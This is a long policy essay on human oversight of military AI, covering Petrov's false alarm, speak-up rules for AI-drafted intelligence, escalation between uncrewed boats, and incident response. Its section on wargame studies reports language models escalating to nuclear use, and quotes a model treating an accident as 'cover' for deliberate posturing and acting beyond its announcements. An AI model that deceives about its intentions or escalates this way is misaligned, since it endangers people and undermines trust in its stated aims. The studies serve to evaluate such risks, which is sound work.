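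Anyone who raises a doubt also needs protection, since the superior who receives it may write their next evaluation. Müller and colleagues warn that differences in rank and power can lead the staff who integrate AI systems to keep quiet about problems. A unit can log each doubt and its answer, promise not to punish honest doubts that turn out to be wrong, and have someone outside the chain of command check that it keeps the promise.

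Refusing an unlawful order is different from raising a doubt or stopping an operation. A person who refuses takes no part, but the operation may continue with somebody else. US military law presumes that orders are lawful, so a subordinate who refuses an order after wrongly judging it unlawful risks a court-martial. An order to board a ship based on a false report may look lawful to everyone who receives it. They need a way to say that the evidence is weak without accusing anyone of a crime.

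Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing outside the normal chain of command, for example to an inspector general or a member of Congress. It can expose a unit that suppresses doubts, but an inspector's inquiry takes weeks or months, so it will rarely stop an imminent operation.

### The cease-fire on a firing range

Soldiers already have the authority to stop firing on ranges. Under an Army machine-gun manual published by The Black Vault, anyone who notices an unsafe condition must immediately call "cease fire", and only the officer in charge can restart the firing. West Point MWR's *Annex C*, a safety briefing for an indoor range at the US Military Academy, also lets anyone who sees an unsafe act call a cease-fire. The shooters then take their fingers off the triggers, put their weapons on safe and wait for instructions.

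A private can stop a colonel from shooting but can't order the colonel to resume. This makes sense because an unnecessary stop wastes a few minutes, while resuming by mistake can kill someone. Under the manual, making the call is also a duty, so the private doesn't have to justify speaking up.

A targeting cell could copy the firing range's single known phrase, immediate halt and separate authority to restart. But stopping is easier and safer on a range, where everyone can see a person walking in front of the guns, nobody is shooting back, and the targets will still be there after a pause. An outdated database entry is much harder to see, and a pause in combat can be dangerous.

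### Stanislav Petrov and the false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. A computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalled that the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest" and changed its message from "launch" to "missile strike".

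The evidence in front of Petrov was mixed. His crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction, but the operators who watched for missiles visually saw none. He thought the United States would start a nuclear war with a massive attack, not five missiles. He also knew the satellite system was new and had produced false alarms before. The alert had passed all 28 or 29 checks, and he found such a strong result suspicious. He called headquarters and reported a malfunction. He was not sure he was right, and 30 years later he put the odds at 50-50.

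Accounts differ on what procedure required of Petrov. The BBC describes his decision as a breach of instructions, because he was supposed to report launches to his superiors and rely on the computer's readings. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, concludes that the alarm apparently went up the whole chain to the General Staff automatically, and that Petrov's assessment followed it. If so, Petrov passed on a doubt about the alarm, which is concern escalation, rather than withholding the alarm itself, and he had no power to stop anything. Petrov said that no rule set how long he could think before reporting.

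Petrov is often credited with preventing a nuclear war. Chatham House, a British policy institute, says only that the alarm could have led to a "preliminary command", which would have made it physically possible to transmit a launch order but was not itself one. According to Podvig, Soviet leaders would then normally have waited for confirmation, typically nuclear explosions on their own territory. Three further command centres stood between Petrov's and any decision, and there is no evidence that the General Staff was preparing to act. Podvig therefore thinks a catastrophe would have been extremely unlikely even without Petrov.

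Anyone designing a rule can learn from the Petrov case, because the strongest safeguard was probably the requirement to wait for evidence that did not come from the satellites. That requirement would have applied whoever was on duty. Petrov believed that his colleagues, all professional soldiers taught to obey, would have raised the alarm. His reasoning that five missiles were too few for a real attack would not have helped if the same fault had shown 500. He also doubted the system partly because it was unreliable, so a rare false alarm from a better system might have been more convincing.

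Another incident Podvig describes shows why individual judgement is not enough, even when nearly everyone exercises it. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent an order to go on combat alert to about 30 command centres of the Soviet missile forces. All but one recognised the mistake. If each of 30 centres independently has a 29 in 30 chance of recognising such a mistake, the chance that all of them will is (29/30)³⁰, or about 36 per cent. A force therefore needs something better than a 97 per cent chance of good judgement in each unit if a single unit obeying a mistaken order is enough to cause harm.

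Petrov received a reprimand for mistakes in his logbook. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) report in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that he believed investigators wanted a scapegoat for hardware that had been rushed into service. An officer who heard about this would have had less reason to speak up in a similar situation.

The alarm probably came from sunlight reflected off high clouds above an American missile field. The following year, the Soviet Union apparently assigned another satellite to watch the fields from a different angle, so that at least one view would always be free of reflections.

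### Training juniors to challenge seniors

Airlines have the longest experience with this problem. In 1978 a United Airlines jet ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing-gear fault, and ten people died. Other crew members had mentioned the fuel but not pressed the point. Accident investigators recommended training captains to listen and other crew members to be assertive, and airlines developed what they now call crew resource management.

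Reviews by the psychologist Eduardo Salas and colleagues in 2001 and 2006 found that crews generally liked this training and often worked together better in simulators. The reviews could not establish that it prevented accidents, because airline crashes are rare and aircraft and warning systems improved over the same decades.

Hospitals provide more data on outcomes. Neily and colleagues (2010) studied a programme in US veterans' hospitals that taught surgical teams to hold briefings, use checklists and challenge one another. Deaths after surgery fell by 18 per cent in 74 hospitals that had received the training and by 7 per cent in 34 that had not yet received it. This is encouraging, but the hospitals were not assigned at random, and nobody can tell how much of the difference was due to junior staff speaking up rather than to the checklists.

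Experiments in teaching clinicians to speak up have had mixed results. Pian-Smith and colleagues (2009) taught trainee anaesthetists to challenge a questionable decision twice before taking further action, and the trainees then challenged senior doctors more often in a simulated operation. But in a randomised trial by Raemer and colleagues (2016), practising anaesthetists who had attended a workshop on speaking up spoke up no more than those who had not attended.

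Training alone therefore looks like a weak safeguard. It can give a junior a phrase to use, but the junior may still expect to be ignored or punished. None of these studies involved combat, where rank probably matters more and there is less time to argue. An armed force should practise the whole exchange, including the superior's answer, and give the junior someone else to call if the superior doesn't answer.

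### A rule for intelligence reports drafted with AI

In spring 2026, according to CNN, US forces prepared to board a Chinese cargo ship because an analyst's report, based on a chatbot's false conclusion, placed nuclear weapons components on board. A rule for such reports could read as follows:

1. The analyst labels each claim that AI helped to produce, names the tool and the sources it used, and states whether the AI drew a conclusion or only edited the text. Anyone who copies the claim copies the label.
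2. If a claim could justify the use of force, a second analyst opens the original evidence and writes down what it shows before reading the AI's conclusion.
3. A named officer approves the report or sends it back.
4. Nobody boards or strikes until the commander's staff have confirmed the decisive claim from the original evidence and, where possible, from a source that the AI did not use. A commander who thinks waiting is more dangerous can make an exception, but must record the reason beforehand.
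5. Anyone who handles the report or prepares the operation can dispute a claim. The watch officer has to answer within 15 minutes, or half the time left before the operation if that is shorter. Preparations may continue, but nobody boards or strikes before the answer, and nobody suffers for an honest doubt.

In the ship case, the analyst asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports, citing CNN, that the chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into a standard format. That format did not show readers that a chatbot had drawn the conclusion, but the label in step 1 would have.

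In step 2, a second analyst would have compared the manifest reporting with the claim about nuclear components. It is hard to say how quickly this would have exposed the mistake, because nobody has disclosed what material the chatbot misidentified, as TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* points out. But officials found the error when they looked at the underlying information shortly before the operation, so the evidence seems to have been enough to reveal it. The approver in step 3 could have asked for the comparison before sending out the report.

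Under step 4, the boarding teams could still have prepared, since a commander can stand them down, but the boarding would have had to wait. This is roughly how events turned out, but outsiders don't know whether a procedure required the late check or someone happened to be suspicious. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that, according to CNN's sources, comparable errors had happened before and the services had no standard joint guidelines for catching them. A junior officer on the boarding team could have used step 5 to ask who had seen the evidence, without having to prove the report wrong.

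The rule depends on honest labels. An analyst who uses an unapproved chatbot has a reason to hide it, and a demanding procedure makes hiding it more tempting. Müller and colleagues warn that powerful users may bypass controls that are too restrictive or complicated. Checking also takes analysts' time, as with the vehicle detector's flags, so step 2 covers only claims that could justify force. Analysts may omit a label deliberately or by mistake, so the confirmation in step 4 should apply to every report with such a claim, labelled or not.

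### From a developer's engineer to the commander

Sometimes the first person to find a fault is far from the operation. Suppose a researcher at a developer finds that the latest version of a vehicle detector labels snow-covered tractors as armoured vehicles. She may not know which units use it, and the Anthropic case shows how little a developer can see on a classified network. The integrator is more likely to know, but may be slow to admit a fault that threatens its contract.

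The contract can therefore name a safety officer in the armed force whom the developer may contact directly, with a copy to the integrator. The researcher's notice would include the software version, an example of the wrong output, the conditions in which it occurs, roughly how often it occurs, and any workaround. The safety officer would forward the notice to every commander whose unit runs that version. Each commander would then suspend, restrict or keep using the software, and record why. The US Army already uses safety-of-use messages to warn units about dangerous equipment.

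The researcher can send the notice without knowing anything about operations, which removes much of the difficulty with secrecy. The safety officer can confirm receipt without revealing where the software is in use. Regular notices, including ones that report no new faults, would also make contact seem routine. When Anthropic reportedly asked about Claude's role in the Maduro operation, a senior official treated the question as a reason for distrust.

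A field engineer with a security clearance can speak to the unit directly but depends on its goodwill. Müller and colleagues note that powerful users can overrule integrators and dismiss those who work as outside consultants. The engineer should be able to call the safety officer without the unit's permission, and any request to remove an engineer who has done so should need approval from someone outside the unit.

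Letting a company's engineer switch off software in the middle of an operation would be unwise, because a sudden shutdown could leave a crew without a system it relies on. The Pentagon said it feared Anthropic would do this. Müller and colleagues propose a central method for shutting down a malfunctioning model. The armed force should control that method, and the engineer should have a guaranteed way to reach the person in charge of it.

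If a company suppresses the notice, its staff can turn to whistleblowing. American law protects many defence-contractor employees who tell certain officials, including inspectors general, about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It does not entitle them to give classified details to a journalist.

### When stopping costs lives

The strongest argument against stopping an operation when someone raises a doubt is that delay can also get people killed. A platoon under fire may need a strike within two minutes. An enemy who learns that conflicting evidence triggers a pause will also try to create such evidence.

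There is good reason to reject a single threshold of doubt for stopping every operation, because the harms of going ahead and of waiting vary. Let *p* be the probability that the doubt is justified, *H* the harm from going ahead if it is, and *L* the harm from waiting if it isn't. Waiting does less expected harm when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which is the same as *p* being greater than *L* / (*L* + *H*).

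For a cargo ship on a long voyage, *L* is small because a navy can follow the ship and board it later. If boarding it wrongly would be 50 times as harmful as delaying a justified boarding by six hours, waiting makes sense if the doubt has more than about a two per cent chance of being right. Suppose instead that an air-defence crew sees a track that could be a missile or a friendly jet. If firing wrongly would kill two people and holding fire wrongly would kill ten, the crew should hold fire only if the chance of a friendly jet is above 83 per cent. These numbers are invented, but commanders can work out such thresholds beforehand and turn them into simple rules, as they could have for the Patriot crews.

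| Situation | What a doubt should do |
|---|---|
| Boarding a ship that the navy can follow | Any specific doubt holds the boarding until someone checks the evidence |
| Planned strike on a building | Any specific doubt holds the strike; the commander needs a written reason to override it |
| Strike to support troops under fire | The strike continues while someone checks, but anyone who sees civilians or friendly troops in the target area can stop it |
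| Defence against an incoming missile | The crew follows a drilled rule for holding fire; other doubts wait until after the engagement |

The third row still accepts some risk to civilians whom nobody has seen. People will also disagree about *H* and *L*, especially when *L* involves the commander's own soldiers and *H* involves strangers. A commander under attack will struggle to weigh them fairly, which is another reason to set the thresholds in advance.

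Forces can often gain time or keep an action reversible for longer, for example by following a vehicle instead of striking it, or by launching aircraft with orders not to engage until a second message arrives. Müller and colleagues suggest fitting weapons used in an initial attack with a way to abort at the last minute. Such a mechanism helps only if a doubt can reach its operator before impact, so crews should time the whole chain in exercises, from the analyst's first call to the abort.

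## Keeping an AI error from escalating a conflict between states

Conflict escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of hostilities between states. It can begin with an event that injures nobody, or with a false report like the one that nearly sent US troops aboard a Chinese cargo ship. After an AI error, an armed force can recall its own aircraft, but it cannot control how another state responds if the error affected that state's forces. The other state usually knows very little about the error when it decides what to do.

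### An encounter between two uncrewed boats

The United States and China both have uncrewed surface vessels. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists the American Ghost Fleet as deployed and the Chinese patrol ship JARI-USV-A as demonstrated.

Two states, North and South, might each send an armed uncrewed boat into waters both claim. At night, North's boat mistakes a drifting fishing net for an obstacle and swerves towards South's boat. Both are travelling at 30 knots, so they close the 1,000 metres between them in about 32 seconds. South's software classifies a fast, direct approach as an attack and fires a warning burst. North's software classifies gunfire as an attack and fires back, disabling South's boat. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that an autonomous patrol could misread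 warning shots as hostile in this way and start or recommend return fire.

Ten kilometres away, the captain of a crewed South frigate learns that North has fired on a South vessel. The captain can see the tracks and the damage but not the net, so cannot tell a malfunction from an ordered attack.

How the captain interprets the event will depend heavily on the political situation. Suppose that in quiet times a deliberate attack produces such an approach in one encounter in 10,000, and a malfunction produces one in 1,000. The chance that this one is deliberate is then about 9 per cent. In a crisis, a deliberate attack might produce such an approach in one encounter in 200. If the malfunction rate stays the same, the chance that this one is deliberate rises to 83 per cent, although the boat has behaved the same way. South probably doesn't know the malfunction rate, because North has every reason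 to keep it secret, whereas Stanislav Petrov at least knew in 1983 that his own satellites were unreliable.

Time pressure makes this worse. North's officers might need ten minutes to retrieve the boat's log and find the net, while South's captain might have two minutes before North's nearest crewed ship could fire. Each captain also knows that the other may be about to shoot, which makes waiting more dangerous for both, even if neither wants a fight.

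The two programs can also produce a result that neither would produce alone. In 2011, two Amazon sellers used software to price a biology textbook, *The Making of a Fly*. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at 1.2706 times the first's. Each rule made sense to the seller who chose it, but together they raised both prices by about 27 per cent each round, and one price reached $23.7 million before anyone intervened. Similarly, South's engineers could test their boat for years without discovering how it behaves opposite North's, because North won't share its software.

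| Step | What could interrupt it |
|---|---|
| North's boat swerves towards South's | The boat slows down when it cannot identify an obstacle, and shows lights that mean it is out of control |
| South's boat fires a warning burst | The software may only move away; a person has to authorise any shot |
| North's boat fires back | The software withdraws from gunfire and calls its operator |
| South's captain considers an attack | The captain calls North's control station on a radio channel that somebody monitors, and standing orders say to wait while no crew is in danger |

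North or South can adopt most of these measures alone, but the radio channel and the lights work only if the other side knows about them.

The absence of a crew may also limit escalation. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump approved strikes and then called them off. He said they might have killed about 150 people over the loss of an unmanned aircraft. But states may also be more willing to act against uncrewed craft. In December 2016, a Chinese navy boat seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea while the ship that had launched it was nearby. China returned the drone five days later. The Chinese navy probably would not have seized a crewed boat so readily.

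### Language models in simulated crises

The boats' software steers them and fires their weapons. In a crisis, language models are more likely to be used at headquarters, where staff may have them summarise reports or draft courses of action. Researchers have had such models play national leaders to try to find out whether they tend to recommend force.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Rivera and colleagues, is an early study of this risk. They tested five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each simulation, one model controlled eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days and could choose actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up arms against one another, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Developers replaced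 these models long ago, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest, but later researchers have reused the design.

Rivera and colleagues had no human players for comparison. Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, gave the same fictional crisis between the United States and China to teams drawn from more than 100 national security experts and to language models that simulated such teams. They found considerable agreement overall between the humans and the models, with differences that depended on the model and the instructions. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, therefore goes a little too far in summarising the models as significantly more aggressive than the humans. Whether the simulated players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, which is more worrying for anyone who wants to rehearse a crisis with a model.

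Payne's own experiment used newer models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides acted simultaneously. The options ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war, and the models were given only verbal descriptions of them, without numbers.

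Claude used tactical nuclear weapons or went further in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. The total was 32 of 42 sides, counting both sides of the games that models played against themselves. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions, which included threats and signals.

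Payne also built accidents into the games. With a small probability, the program replaced a player's chosen action with a more escalatory one, and only that player knew it was an accident. At least one accident occurred in 86 per cent of the games. Three sides reached strategic nuclear war, two of them by accident. In both cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action, a final nuclear warning in one and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the accident turned it into all-out war. An error is more dangerous when the intended action is already close to all-out war.

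The rules of the game let players know when their own moves were accidents but hid this from their opponents. In one game, Claude reasoned that its accident "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing". A government could reason the same way, which is one reason its rivals may not believe it when it says an attack was a mistake.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently under a deadline. It crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline (one side in six) and in all eight of its games with one. Its win rate rose from zero to 75 per cent with a deadline. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so the stories may explain part of the difference. Still, it would be unwise to call a model cautious after testing it only without time pressure.

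The rules probably also contributed to the high rates of nuclear use. Every game ended with a winner and a loser, so a concession could look like a step towards losing, whereas real leaders can agree to end a conflict without a winner. Nobody in the games had to live with the consequences of using nuclear weapons.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted the design of Rivera and colleagues to measure attacks on civilians instead. One model controlled all six nations in a simulated air war for 14 turns, and each nation could choose three of 30 actions per turn. Five of the 30 actions were strikes on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models, split equally among settings in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

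| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 (2.03 to 4.91) |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 (0.41 to 2.59) |
| Gemini-2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 (0.11 to 1.69) |

Six nations, each allowed three actions per turn, can take 252 actions over 14 turns, and even LLaMA-3.1 directed only about 1.4 per cent of them at civilian targets. Choosing at random would have produced around 42 civilian strikes per simulation. The models clearly avoided such targets most of the time, but a rare choice becomes likely over a long enough sequence. Drinkall used past conflicts to estimate the civilian casualties from each strike on a civilian or dual-use target, and the average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

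In Drinkall's test of strike counts, only the difference between Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 was statistically significant. Drinkall acknowledges that half of the available actions were military strikes, which may have encouraged aggression, and that the study has no baseline of human decisions.

### How a buyer could use these tests

These experiments can show that a model's recommendations change when they shouldn't, and that one model is more likely than another to recommend force under the same conditions. None of them estimates how often a fielded system would start a war. The models played leaders with full authority, whereas a fielded model would usually advise a staff officer, who can ignore it or follow it too readily. The experiments also provide no evidence about the software in the two boats, which may not contain a language model.

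Suppose South's navy is considering a model that drafts options for officers on watch. Before buying it, testers could give it the report on the disabled boat 100 times, then repeat the test with one change at a time, such as a five-minute deadline, a note that nobody was aboard, or a message from North that its boat had malfunctioned. They would count how many drafts recommend an attack in each version. If the count rises from 5 to 40 when only the deadline changes, the navy has a good reason to reject the model or forbid its use under time pressure. It is also a bad sign if the message about a malfunction makes no difference.

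The navy should set the pass mark before it sees the results, and it should test the version of the model it will use, with the same instructions and data. The test needs many runs, since a model that never recommends an attack in 30 runs could still do so in up to about one run in ten. Testers should also give officers the report with and without the model's draft and compare their decisions, because the draft's effect on those decisions is what matters most to the navy.

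A developer can run a general version of the test before supplying its model to anyone and give buyers the results. Even without knowing about a customer's operations, it can discover that the model never proposes a concession. But a developer that knows the exact scenarios could train the model to pass them, so the buyer should keep some of its own secret. Drinkall argues that choosing a model amounts to choosing a level of legal and moral risk. A buyer who never runs such a comparison takes on that risk without knowing how high it is.

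### Pledges of human control

Governments have made their strongest promises about nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The second statement is narrower in a way that matters for accidents, because a human can make the decision and still rely on a false warning from a machine, which was the danger in 1983. The word "informing" at least touches on this problem. Russia was not a party to either statement. *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (News, 2026) reports that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin jointly declared, after meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, that "a nuclear war cannot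 be won and must never be fought", but that sentence does not deal with AI.

The Biden administration's ban has almost certainly lapsed. But in the defence act for 2025, Congress had separately made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use requires positive human action.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023, covers military AI in general. Under it, states should review the legality of weapons, define each system's uses, have senior officials oversee high-consequence applications, test systems throughout their service, and be able to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. The first version included the pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but the United States removed it before other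 states joined that November. The declaration isn't legally binding, and China and Russia have not endorsed it.

The United States launched the declaration at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" that restored the nuclear pledge. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a set of 20 principles that affirm human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons and call for clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China, the states most likely to meet each other's autonomous vessels in the Pacific, declined.

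Müller and colleagues point out that the Political Declaration and the Seoul blueprint do not distinguish between using AI to decide whether to go to war and using it in a war already under way. This distinction is central for South's captain, because a mistaken shot that may kill people unnecessarily during a war may start one in peacetime.

### Rules for encounters at sea

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with crewed ships. In the 1960s their navies shadowed each other at close range, collided, and practised attacks on each other's vessels. In May 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations, use agreed signals when manoeuvring close together, and give notice of exercises that could endanger shipping. It also banned them from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the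 other side's ships. Naval officers from both countries met every year to review the incidents.

The agreement did not limit the number of ships or allow inspections. John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. The agreement is a plausible reason, though political relations also changed in those years. It did not prevent deliberate collisions, such as in 1988, when two Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because Moscow objected to their route through waters it claimed.

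Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" on this model in *AI and International Stability* (2021). In the encounter between North and South, such an agreement could require uncrewed boats to show a distinctive light, keep a minimum distance, withdraw from warning shots, and carry the contact details of a control station where a person answers. The international collision rules already require a ship that can't manoeuvre properly to show two red lights, one above the other. North's boat could switch these on automatically when its software detects a fault, but it would not have done so for the net, because the software didn't detect its mistake.

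An adversary can exploit predictable behaviour. If South knows that North's boats always withdraw from warning shots, it can drive them out of the disputed waters with a few bullets. North might accept this in exchange for a lower risk of war, or it might insist that its boats hold their position without firing. The agreement only needs to specify which response South should expect.

### The US–China incident channel

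On 25 September 2026, after Trump and Xi had met in Washington, the White House announced that the two countries had set up a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. They had also agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that the Americans write "super intelligence" where the Chinese write "AI". Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

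The announcement did not define "incident". Before the summit, Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* described a proposal under which each side would tell the other if an autonomous system had done something that could look like an attack. This would have covered the two boats. But the published wording does not mention military systems, and the experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly described other kinds of events. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested one trigger might be an AI agent that breaks into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said both leaders should quickly hear about an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

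Triolo added that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, still spoke of an agreement to establish the channel in a speech on 10 November. A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

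After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. In the same interview, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said that "no major military operation" should start without a human. The second version is much weaker, because an exchange of fire between two uncrewed boats is hardly a major operation and could start without a human under the agreement. The Chinese account is vaguer still. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as saying Xi wanted both countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control". Fakti.bg's *Trump and Xi agree on human control over military AI* adds that Bessent did not make clear whether the two sides had agreed on a written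 mechanism.

By 20 November there was no public sign that either government had used the channel, or that it was ready for use. Even a working line helps only if someone answers. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his US counterpart. A line that junior technical staff use every week for routine messages might be harder to ignore than one used only in a crisis.

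### Do such norms need verification?

Sceptics object that nobody can verify promises about software. Inspectors can count missile silos, but they can't tell by looking at a boat whether a person approves its shots. Simmons-Edler and colleagues observe that a loitering munition, a drone that searches for a target and crashes into it, may switch between human-authorised and AI-executed modes depending on the mission. A government could show visitors the first mode and use the second in a war. Showing the code would expose its weaknesses to the enemy without proving that the boat runs the same code.

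The lack of verification is a serious problem for a general promise of human control. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said in A Coruña that governments face a prisoner's dilemma. In such a dilemma, each side does better by breaking the rule whatever the other does, so neither has much reason to keep it without verification. A government would be tempted to remove the human if doing so made a weapon faster and nobody could detect the change.

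Navies have their own reasons to follow signalling rules, just as drivers keep to one side of the road mainly to avoid a collision. North benefits from signalling honestly because South is less likely to sink a boat that shows two red lights when it has lost control. South benefits because it avoids a fight over a fishing net. Each navy can also use its own radar and cameras to check much of the other's behaviour, such as whether a boat keeps its distance, regardless of who or what is steering.

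The reply works only while both sides prefer to avoid a clash. A state that plans a surprise attack could show the red lights to get close, and a state that wants to drive others out of disputed waters may find ambiguity useful. In Payne's games, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time at low levels of escalation, but at middle levels they went further than announced 70 per cent of the time. Language models are not governments, but a government could also build trust in minor encounters and exploit it in a major one. Navies should therefore treat a signal as a reason to wait and look again, not as a reason to let an approaching boat come within striking distance.

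False signals also harm the sender, because a navy that uses the red lights as a trick once can't expect the other side to believe them the next time one of its boats really breaks down. This matters a lot to a navy with hundreds of unreliable boats at sea, but little to one that expects the war to start tomorrow.

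## Responding after an incident

An armed force and its suppliers respond to an incident by detecting it, halting whatever is causing it, preserving the evidence, notifying the people who need to know, investigating, correcting the fault, holding people to account and compensating the victims. AI makes most of these steps harder, mainly because the evidence is easy to lose and several organisations each hold part of it.

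The most closely watched recent case is the missile strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. The strike killed more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children. According to leaked findings, US forces were responsible and had relied on an outdated record of the site.

### The first hours

After a strike, analysts first check whether the weapon hit and damaged its intended target. A missile that destroys a school mislabelled as a target passes this check. Defense One (2026) describes Maven as a system that both generates targets and assesses strike damage, so if both functions rely on the same wrong entry, the assessment may repeat the mistake. Armed forces therefore often learn of civilian deaths from residents, journalists or monitoring groups. They can take much longer to discover that AI contributed, because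 a strike report may name the weapon without mentioning that a language model summarised the target file.

The commander then has to decide how much to halt. Cancelling one strike does nothing about other targets from the same database, but switching off all the software could leave units unable to see where friendly forces are. It may be better to suspend strikes on every target that shares the suspected fault, such as buildings whose records nobody has compared with a recent image.

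The armed force has to be able to suspend an AI system itself. Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's European business, said in October 2026 that neither the company nor the US government could switch off NATO's version of Maven, according to The Vanguard USA's *Palantir says NATO battlefield AI has no kill switch* (2026). This reassures allies, but it also means that a vendor who discovers a dangerous fault can only warn them. The commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) points out that no US rule requires a pause after grave civilian harm. It also reports that Maven supported almost all of some 13,500 US strikes in Iran, so if commanders suspended Maven after Minab, they did so only briefly.

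Preserving evidence is urgent because much of it can disappear during normal work.

| Evidence | Who is likely to hold it | How investigators can lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and the system's answers | Armed force or integrator | Nobody turned on logging, or the log deletes old entries |
| Model version and settings | Developer and cloud provider | An update replaces them |
| Database entries and images behind the decision | Intelligence agencies | Someone corrects the entry without keeping a copy |
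| What the operator's screen showed, and for how long | Integrator | The software never recorded it |
| Test results and known faults | Developer and design reviewers | Neither organisation may show them to the other |

If a model's answer has been lost, investigators can't recover it by running the prompt again, because language models usually generate text partly at random and even the same version may give a different answer. With the original model, data and settings, investigators can run the prompt 100 times to see how often the error recurs.

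Wartime software changes quickly. According to an official quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*, US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, built about 33 tools inside Maven in the first two weeks of the war. It aimed for a working prototype within 24 hours, and about half of the tools were still in use months later. Most of the tools were for logistics, but an investigator looking into a targeting tool built this way would need a copy of the version in use during the incident, even if the unit had since replaced it.

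Other units need a warning long before anyone has established fault. A message such as "check every site record older than two years against a new image" reveals nothing about a witness or an operation. But Cohen reports in CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that after Minab, Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews. Cohen's sources thought this material could have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes on Iran. The vendor also needs an example of the wrong output, which may have to go to a cleared engineer or have its classified details removed.

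### Safety investigations and disciplinary investigations

Safety investigators look for the causes of an event so that it does not happen again. Disciplinary and criminal investigators try to establish whether somebody broke a rule or a law. Suppose an investigator asks an analyst whether she opened the original image, and she answers, "No, nobody does, there isn't time." Her answer is very useful to a safety investigator, but in a disciplinary investigation it could end her career, so she has good reason not to give it.

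US military aviation separates safety investigations from legal ones. After a serious crash, an Air Force safety board can promise witnesses, and the contractors who built the aircraft, that nobody will use their statements to punish or sue them. A second board gathers its own evidence for legal purposes and normally publishes a report. In *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the Air Force could refuse public records requests for confidential statements made to safety investigators.

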